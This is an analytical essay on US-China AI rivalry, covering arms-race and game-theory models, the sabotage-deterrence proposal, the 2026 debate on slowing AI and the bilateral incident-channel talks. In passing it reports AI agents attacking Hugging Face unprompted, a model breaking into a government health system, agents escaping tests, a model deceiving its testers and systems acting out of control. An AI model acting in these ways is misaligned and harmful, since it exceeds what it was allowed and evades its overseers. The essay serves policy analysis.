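Supporters of coexistence question how much a lead of a few months secures. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and could not turn that monopoly into lasting control over Soviet behaviour. A lead in AI models is shorter, and an open-weight model with similar abilities usually follows within months. American companies had far more computing power than Chinese ones from 2023 to 2025, but the gap between their models never exceeded 14 months, which suggests that more chips kept the United States ahead but did not let it pull away.

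The best reply is that AI may be able to design better AI, whereas nuclear weapons could not design better nuclear weapons. If AI can take over most AI research, the record since 2023 is a poor guide to what will happen next. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI will improve itself fast enough for the leader to pull away before the follower copies, steals or rediscovers its advances. A supporter of coexistence who expects this might well support tight chip controls, while a hawk who doubts it would have less reason to risk a crisis to extend the lead by a few months.

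### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner also argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make AI safe. Suppose an American company is seven months ahead and finds that its newest model deceives its testers. It could spend three months finding out why and still be four months ahead. A company only two months ahead would have to choose between fixing the problem and keeping its lead. The argument appeals to people on both sides because it gives those who care most about safety a reason to support export controls.

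An American company has time to spare only if its models are ahead. A 31-month advantage in data centres does not give it 31 months if a Chinese competitor could release an equally capable model in seven. To use the time, the company also has to know roughly how large its lead is, and estimates since 2023 have ranged from four months to 14. A cautious company would plan on having only about four.

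For an American company to stop safely, its closest competitor also has to be Chinese, and at present it usually is not. The models that pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth place were American. A company that stopped for three months would lose customers to other American companies long before a Chinese one caught up. No single company can therefore safely use the country's lead over China unless its American competitors stop too, which only the government or an agreement among the companies could bring about.

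A three-month lead may be enough to repair a known fault, but not to solve a problem that researchers do not yet understand. The company would also have to protect the model from theft during that time, because a stolen copy would end the lead at once. Keeping the model private would at least make distillation harder.

A lead can only postpone the danger from Chinese models. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. If Chinese developers reach a dangerous level of ability seven months after American ones, the delay will have helped most if the Americans have used it to find safety methods that Chinese developers can also use, and are willing to share them.

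The people with the strongest reason to want a lead may also be the least willing to give up any of it by slowing down. Someone who thinks AI will soon speed up its own development will expect each month in the lead to be worth more than the last, and a pause to sacrifice more. A government that wanted the lead for safety would need to decide beforehand what findings would make it slow down, and for how long. Otherwise it would have to make that decision when it seemed to have the most to lose by stopping.

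## Whether the two countries are in an AI arms race, and what would slow it

American leaders usually defend rapid AI development by saying that the United States is in a race with China. If so, a country that slows down alone will fall behind. But if China is mostly pursuing other goals, the United States is accepting extra risk to beat a rival that is mostly not racing.

### What counts as an arms race

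In an arms race, two countries build up their arms mainly because of each other. In 1909, for example, Britain ordered eight battleships because it feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding. Germany turned out to be building more slowly than Britain had thought, but by then the extra British ships had given Germany a real reason to worry.

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson expressed the idea as an equation:

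**Change in a country's effort = (k × rival's effort) − (a × own effort) + g**

Here k is how strongly a country reacts to its rival's effort, a is how much the cost of its own effort holds it back, and g covers every reason to build that does not depend on the rival's effort. If both countries have a k of 0.5, an a of 1 and a g of 10, each settles at an effort of 20. If neither reacted to the other, each would settle at 10. Half of their effort comes from the race, and in principle they could agree to give up that half. If k were larger than a in both countries, they would keep building until one of them ran out of money or they went to war.

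Much of what people call the AI race is commercial competition among American companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes them as being in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". If every Chinese laboratory closed, OpenAI would still have to keep up with Anthropic. American law could restrain this competition, but a deal with Beijing would barely affect it.

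A country can also race against a rival that is not racing. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built hundreds to catch up. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful. The American build-up gave Soviet leaders good reason to begin the one that Americans had wrongly thought was under way.

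### Whether China is racing

In a 2017 plan, the Chinese government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Some Chinese companies also want the most advanced systems. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company is aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He has also said the company is short of advanced chips rather than money.

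Most of Beijing's numerical AI targets are about use. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for adoption of AI agents and smart devices in industry, public services and government to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan sets no date for building a model better than any American one.

Plans are weak evidence, because a government can announce one goal and pursue another. Beijing's rationing of Nvidia's H200 chips is stronger evidence, because it hurt Chinese AI companies. A government that expected the first country with superhuman AI to dominate the other within a few years would probably have taken every chip it could get. But officials let in H200s mainly for training new models, so they evidently care about the frontier too.

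A crash programme would also need somewhere to put its chips, and the largest known Chinese sites have only a small fraction of the computing power of the largest American one. China could spread a secret project over many ordinary data centres or rent chips abroad, but it would still have to take the chips from companies that already have too few.

The evidence suggests that Chinese leaders want to stay close to the frontier but are not sacrificing their other goals to reach it first. American leaders have been more explicit about wanting to win. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026 (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

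The two governments react to each other most clearly over chips. US export controls sped up China's effort to make its own, and the US has tightened the controls repeatedly as Chinese companies found ways around them. That part of the rivalry fits the definition of an arms race fairly well. The contest to build the best model looks more like a race among American companies, with Chinese companies close behind. Too little is public about military uses of AI to say whether the two militaries are racing each other.

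China could still start racing for the frontier if its leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. American officials who talk about winning give them some reason to believe this.

### The deterrence model and the spiral model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of how states respond to threats. In the deterrence model, the danger comes from a state that wants to expand and is looking for weakness. Concessions encourage it, as British and French concessions encouraged Hitler in the 1930s. In the spiral model, two states that mainly want to be safe are caught in a security dilemma, and threats make both more afraid. Many historians have described Europe before 1914 this way.

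In the deterrence model, the rival is an expansionist state that firmness restrains and reassurance tempts. In the spiral model, the rival is insecure, so firmness backfires by frightening it, while reassurance calms it. People who put deterrence first generally assume that China fits the deterrence model, while supporters of managed coexistence assume that much of the rivalry is a spiral.

The debate on AI involves the same disagreement. Chinese leaders who see a gigantic data centre in Tennessee may conclude that they cannot win and become more willing to bargain, if the deterrence model is right, or they will order a bigger one, if the spiral model is. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need enough AI capability to defend themselves, but asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. Americans who want such an advantage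 seldom answer that question, which is the most important one about their plan under the spiral model.

How a country responds when its rival eases pressure is one test of the deterrence and spiral models. The deterrence model implies that Beijing would have treated the return of American chip sales in 2025 and 2026 as weakness and pressed for more, while the spiral model implies that it would have relaxed its drive for self-sufficiency. Beijing continued that drive and rationed the chips, which suggests that its chip policy no longer depends much on the latest US action.

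This is evidence against the idea that a few American concessions would quickly slow the race. But it is a poor test of the spiral model, because after Washington's reversals over the H20, Chinese officials had little reason to trust that the H200 would stay on sale.

China can also fit both models at once. It wants to change Taiwan's status, and American firmness may be stopping it from trying. But an AI system escaping human control would serve none of China's ambitions, so it is easier to believe that Beijing mainly wants safety on that subject. Someone could reasonably favour deterrence in the Taiwan Strait and reassurance in talks on AI accidents.

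### Two versions of the race

Game theory makes it possible to say exactly what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each country must choose whether to race or to show restraint, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the country making the choice:

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

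Both countries do best if both restrain, perhaps because they have time to make AI safe. The worst result for either is to hold back while the other races ahead. Suppose a country thinks the other will restrain with probability p. Its expected payoffs are:

**Restrain: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p**

**Race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p**

If p is the probability that the other country holds back, restraint is at least as good as racing when 1 + 3p is at least 2 + p, or when p is at least 1/2. Each country will therefore hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both countries prefer mutual restraint and need only enough confidence in each other to reach it.

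The confidence they need depends on how bad it is to be outrun. If that outcome is worth 0 instead of 1, the expected payoff from restraint is 4p, and p must be at least 2/3 for restraint to be worthwhile. A country that fears permanent domination therefore needs much more assurance than one that fears losing some export sales, even though both would prefer that nobody raced.

Now swap the 4 and the 3, so that each country's best outcome is to race while the other holds back:

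| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

Restraint is now worth 1 + 2p and racing 2 + 2p, so racing is better by 1 whatever the other country does. Both countries race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Confidence that the other country will hold back doesn't help, because a country that was certain of this would still do better by racing.

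Much of the policy dispute is about which of these games the two countries are playing. Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which getting ahead is the best result. People who fear losing control of AI are usually describing an assurance game, since there is no benefit in being first to build a system that nobody can control. Someone can switch from one view to the other by changing their mind about how dangerous AI is, even if their opinion of China stays the same.

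Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied that game to American companies, reporting that any laboratory that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage. This is also true in an assurance game, which is what executives describe when they say they would slow down if everyone else did. Their saying so proves little, because in either game a player that intends to race gains by persuading the other to hold back, and so has the same reason as a sincere player to speak well of restraint.

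The way out of the race also depends on the game. In an assurance game, inspections, open channels and small steps of restraint can be enough, because they raise p. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. For example, suppose lost trade reduced a country's payoff from racing against a restrained rival from 4 to 2. Mutual restraint would then be better, with a payoff of 3, and the countries would be back in an assurance game with a threshold of 1/2.

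Repetition can also make cooperation worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries race in every round after one cheats, the cheater gains 1 at first, by getting 4 instead of 3, and then loses 1 in each later round. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is always below one half. This may be why arms control worked between countries that could each answer a violation by building more missiles. The same threat would not work for AI if a single successful sprint could end the contest, so the belief in a decisive lead is itself a cause of racing.

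The two countries may also be playing different games. The United States is ahead, so if both stopped now, China would be frozen in second place. If that were worth only 2 to China instead of 4, it would gain 1 by racing, whatever Washington did, even though the United States would still be playing an assurance game. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued that China's advances made collaboration the rational American response. By October 2026, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, they were warning that Beijing would reject any deal that left it permanently second, and wanted Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. In the game's terms, they want to lower China's payoff from racing because restraint alone does not offer it enough.

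### How racing makes AI less safe

A developer in a race can still choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of that choice, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

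The teams also dislike losing to each other, and "enmity" measures how much. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who builds the AI as long as it works. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is a little more likely to win, and the greater its enmity, the more it values that. The cost is a higher chance of disaster, but only if it was going to win anyway. With n teams, the two effects balance at:

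**Safety = μ ÷ (enmity × n)**

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. The formula also shows why the number of competitors matters. A team with one rival will win half the time, so it bears a large part of the risk it creates by cutting corners. A team with four rivals will win only a fifth of the time, so it bears less of that risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if all of them know everyone's. When μ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

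| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals make disaster more likely in every column, and less enmity makes it less likely wherever the risk is above zero. Surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities can also make disaster more likely. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is only 0.3, and disaster follows 70 percent of the time. The team would have taken more precautions if it had not known it had a close rival.

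As an exception to the result on the number of teams, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With a μ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

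This model supports both the deterrence-first argument that a larger American lead would let the leader take more care and the coexistence argument that less hostility would have the same effect. But the teams in the real race are companies, and most of the strongest are American. A better relationship with Beijing would reduce hostility between American and Chinese companies but not among the American ones.

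Later models have changed some of these results. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modeled races in which a team that is slightly behind can sometimes win. They found that publicity leads teams to cut corners if they discover they are close, but teams that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to do so. On balance, publicity made disaster more likely only in races where a small lead was usually enough to win. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues took account of how long the race would last and concluded that strict safety rules help in some conditions but hold back useful work in others.

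This matters for any plan under which Washington and Beijing tell each other what their AI can do. Under the original model, such openness could speed up the race when the two are nearly level. But the model's teams cannot make agreements, so it leaves out the main reason for openness, which is that two countries need to know something about each other's progress to tell whether an agreement is holding. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

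### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed another way to restrain a race. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival build AI capable of dominating it. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing as fast as it can.

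Hendrycks and his co-authors called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and thought it already existed to some extent because large AI projects are easy to attack. A rival could spy on a project, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling of the data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. They wanted governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

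Despite its name, the proposal is closer to deterrence by denial than to nuclear retaliation, because the threat is to make a bid for dominance fail. It also draws on both strategic positions. It relies on power rather than trust, but each country must accept that the other can stop its most ambitious projects, which rules out the decisive lead that some supporters of deterrence-first want.

The threat of sabotage can deter a country only if its rival can detect the project in time. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show which programs are running in it or whether researchers have found a way to get the same result with a tenth of the chips. Spies might find out, since AI companies are poor at keeping secrets, but a government that relied on spies would still have to worry about projects they had missed.

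The threshold is harder to define because AI improves gradually and no single training run clearly marks a bid for dominance, whereas a missile launch is a definite event. Suppose that a successful American bid for dominance would do Beijing 100 units of harm, and that sabotage would certainly stop it but carry a 30 percent chance of a war that did 60 units of harm. The expected harm from sabotage is then 18 units, so Beijing would gain by attacking if it put the chance of American dominance above 18 percent. If sabotage worked only half the time, the figure would be 36 percent. In either case, Beijing could attack a project that it thought would probably fail to achieve dominance.

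Defenders of the idea can answer that uncertainty also deters, because a government that does not know where the threshold lies will stay well away from it. Such deterrence works better for a secret government project than for an industry in which several companies release a better model every few months, because Washington would have to keep all of them below a threshold that nobody had defined.

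Escalation is the most serious objection. A Chinese attack on a data centre in Tennessee would be an attack on American soil, and the site might be serving hospitals and banks. Mazarr and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite policy, which is to warn that such attacks would bring a proportional response. A government cannot easily combine that warning with a policy that requires it to treat some attacks on data centres as a normal part of deterrence.

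Accidents would make an arms race worse. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. If such a swarm had attacked a Chinese data centre while both governments were expecting sabotage, Beijing would have struggled to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are probably right that a country close to decisive superiority would face sabotage, and American planners who want such superiority should take that into account. The threat of sabotage is a reason to expect danger near the end of a race, but it is much less convincing as a way to keep the race under control. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, and if they could agree on that, they could probably also agree on limits.

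### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

On July 28, 2026, a group of 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By mid-September nearly 1,400 had signed the statement.

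The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they wanted governments to prepare ways of coordinating later. Even a government that wants to win the race can support this, since preparing a way to slow down does not oblige anyone to use it.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on September 12, giving two reasons to slow the rate at which AI models improve in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He argued that spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

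Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it.

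Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development three times in three days, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. He argued that slowing down would help China catch up. Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, quotes him blaming a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump's instinct against slowing down.

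Whether a slowdown helps China catch up depends on how long it lasts and who joins it. If American companies stopped improving their models for a year and Chinese ones did not, China would probably overtake them, since its models trail by only about seven months. Amodei, who never proposed such a stop, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The essay instead outlined a law that would make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

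Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days and notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Fourteen days is about 7 percent of a seven-month lead, and six weeks is about 20 percent. A 90-day wait would use up more than 40 percent of the lead if all work stopped, and a second would use up most of the rest. But companies could keep doing research with their existing models, so the real loss would be smaller.

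An American slowdown would also leave Chinese developers with less new American work to learn from. If distillation explains as much of China's progress as Washington believes, slower American progress would slow China's too. Officials who accuse Chinese companies of copying on an industrial scale cannot easily also claim that those companies would race ahead without new American models to copy.

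The administration had already accepted some delay. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its abilities. In September, Trump took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Delaying a release is different from slowing research, because the company can keep using the model internally. But these cases show that Trump objects less to delay than to rules that would take the decision away from him.

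*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slowly. It also argues that the United States could not solve the problem by slowing down alone, so even a president who wanted to follow public opinion would need Beijing's help.

Beijing's first response, like Trump's, was discouraging. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought that the Americans calling for a slowdown and those opposing it both wanted to contain China. *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (Huxiu, 2026), a republished essay, compared the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a trap in Chinese history in which the host planned to kill his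 guest. The essay argued that China would have to accept tests and monitoring based on American industry standards if it joined, and that Americans would accuse it of neglecting the world's safety if it refused.

Amodei presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead, and he wants Washington to keep its export controls while seeking Chinese cooperation. Chinese officials can reasonably read that as an offer that would keep China permanently in second place.

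Xi nevertheless said at the White House on September 24 that AI must always remain "under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit*, 2026). Trump had just written that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think that China's refusal reflected the state of its relations with Washington and could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is plausible and consistent with Xi's remark, but Xi did not offer to slow anything down.

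Actions would be better evidence of good faith than speeches if they required a sacrifice. Anthropic's waiting period is weak evidence, because its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. A delay that let a competitor release a better model first would give Beijing stronger evidence that American companies mean what they say.

The hardest problem is that Trump fears a slowdown would let China catch up, while Beijing fears it would prevent China from doing so. Keeping the export controls helps ease Trump's fear but makes Beijing's worse. Beijing would more easily accept an identical waiting period in both countries, with no limit on how far China may advance. But American companies would usually have to wait first, so Washington would have to decide how much of its seven-month lead it was willing to lose.

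## What the two governments have agreed on AI so far

Since 2024, the United States and China have agreed on a single sentence about nuclear weapons, held a few talks, and promised to warn each other when an AI system causes a serious incident. They have not agreed to slow AI development or to limit how capable their models become.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks on AI followed from the 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi in California and took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. China sent officials from the Foreign Ministry department that handles North America. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests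 that Washington treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as talks on climate had once done.

The Geneva talks on AI produced no joint statement. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions. In August 2024, a Chinese account of talks between Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan indicated that there would be a second round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2024), but it never took place.

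In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Ahead of the new talks under Trump, Asia Society called it the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries.

The Lima statement has no legal force, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping to it. It would also allow AI to analyse the radar data that convinces a president an attack is coming, or to recommend a response, as long as a person makes the final decision. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new.

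The Geneva channel did not outlast Biden's presidency. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel's staffing, and the State Department envoy's position also disappeared.

### A new start in 2026

The next official talks came more than two years after Geneva. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the gap remarkable given how quickly AI was developing.

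Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the agreement four days after the summit, when a Foreign Ministry spokesman answered a question at a daily briefing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda. By July the US government had chosen Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead its delegation, Quartz (2026) reported.

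Lower-level contacts came first. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies there, according to Domino Theory.

On September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in only one sentence, at the end of a report on trade. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, which suggests that Beijing sees it as a new process rather than the second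 round promised in 2024.

Trade negotiators now run the AI talks, which diplomats and technology officials ran in 2024. Bessent and He have more authority than the officials who went to Geneva and can get decisions from their leaders faster. But they also manage the disputes over tariffs and rare earths, so a breakdown in trade talks could easily stop the talks on AI. They have tried to keep at least one dispute out of the AI talks; Huxiu reported that Greer had ruled out discussing chip export controls.

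Meanwhile, Trump publicly opposed new limits on AI. Two days after the New York talks, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, he posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department).

### The September texts

After Xi's visit to Washington, each government published its own list of results. The White House released the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua carried the full Chinese list in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

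| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
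| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The two texts match closely apart from the terminology. Such a close match is unusual for these governments and suggests they negotiated the wording. According to CBS News, the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text never uses it. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the difference may not matter. It would matter if American officials later took "SI incidents" to mean only failures of the most powerful models, while Chinese officials wanted to report deepfakes or fraud as well.

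Neither text defines an incident or commits either country to test, limit or delay any model. The dialogue is for exchanging views, so a government could meet every obligation in the text by attending.

### Three versions of Shenzhen

Accounts of the November 19 meeting in Shenzhen differ. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

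Bessent was more specific the next day, but he gave two versions. The first, quoted by AsiaOne, was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The second was that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved.

The first version is much stricter. Suppose a commander approves a week of air strikes and software then picks each target. That would satisfy the second version, because a person launched the operation, but not the first, because the software would be making military decisions alone. The second version would impose almost no new obligations on the United States, where a 2012 Pentagon directive already required human judgment in the use of force.

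Neither version seems to be in writing, and both come from Bessent's CNBC interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The Lima statement is a firmer commitment because both governments published it in nearly the same words, but it covers only nuclear weapons, so Washington could cite only Bessent's interview if a Chinese drone fired without human approval.

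### Whether the November exchange took place

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the exchange on AI promised for November took place.

In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to Phoenix Television. In a speech on November 10, he said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would share methods for testing models, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, the governments still had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On November 24, five days after the leaders met, a caption beside a column by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the exchange as due that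 month.

Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, and the White House could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. But by Trump's account, he and Xi did not define even the minimum guardrails in that conversation, so they cannot have settled the details of an incident channel then. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel needs

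If AI agents belonging to an American company escaped a test and began breaking into servers in Shanghai, Chinese engineers would see an attack coming from the United States. If Washington quickly explained what had happened, Beijing might not retaliate for an attack nobody had ordered.

For that to work, the two governments need to have settled several things in advance:

| Requirement | Reason | What is public |
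|---|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | Without one, a government can decide that an embarrassing event does not count | Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. There is no joint definition |
| A threshold | If it is too low, staff drown in reports. If it is too high, nobody uses the channel until a crisis | Nothing |
| Staff at both ends | Someone with the authority to respond has to be on duty | Neither government has named an office |
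| A duty to answer | The sender needs to know that the warning reached someone who can act on it | Nothing |

In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. EconoTimes found much the same gaps in mid-November, so the publicly available details had hardly changed in two months.

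Of the four requirements, the threshold is probably the hardest to set. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, according to Huxiu. That is about ten a day, far too many for an emergency line. But counting only incidents that threaten national security leaves open who decides which ones qualify. Huxiu reported that China was insisting on reciprocity and did not want one side to control the definition.

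In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics system. It is unclear whether Washington would have been obliged to warn Beijing, because the model was American and the victim was a third country.

In a second case, according to Huxiu's summary of a CNN report, an American military analyst used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst noticed that the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. A channel that covered only rogue models would miss this kind of accident, in which people act on a chatbot's mistake.

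CNN published the story two days before the New York talks, and Huxiu suggests on that basis that it prompted the agreement. The story is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the leaders had already agreed in May to a dialogue.

Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, proposed an agenda for the November dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would define a major risk and decide which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what the consequences would be for failing to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that there had been too little time in September for such details. The account does not formally speak for Beijing, but its agenda went further than anything Washington had proposed in public.

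Even a prompt warning has to be believed, and a government that had ordered an attack would also have reason to call it an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an attack by American AI agents was deliberate. It also thinks Washington would send a message calling it an accident after 90 percent of real accidents and 60 percent of deliberate attacks. The chance that the attack was deliberate, once a message arrives, is:

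**(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 22 percent**

The message helps only a little. If no message came, the chance would rise to 63 percent by the same reasoning, because Washington would usually have called after a real accident. Silence is therefore more alarming when a channel exists, so an unstaffed channel could be worse than having no channel at all.

The message would help far more if it included evidence that is hard to fake, such as the company's records of what its agents did. If Washington could produce convincing records after 90 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, a message with such records would cut the chance that the incident was deliberate to under 5 percent. Chinese experts would need to know what genuine records look like, which is a good reason to exchange technical information before an incident. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes,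 thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of this sort that reveal nothing sensitive.

### The record of the hotlines

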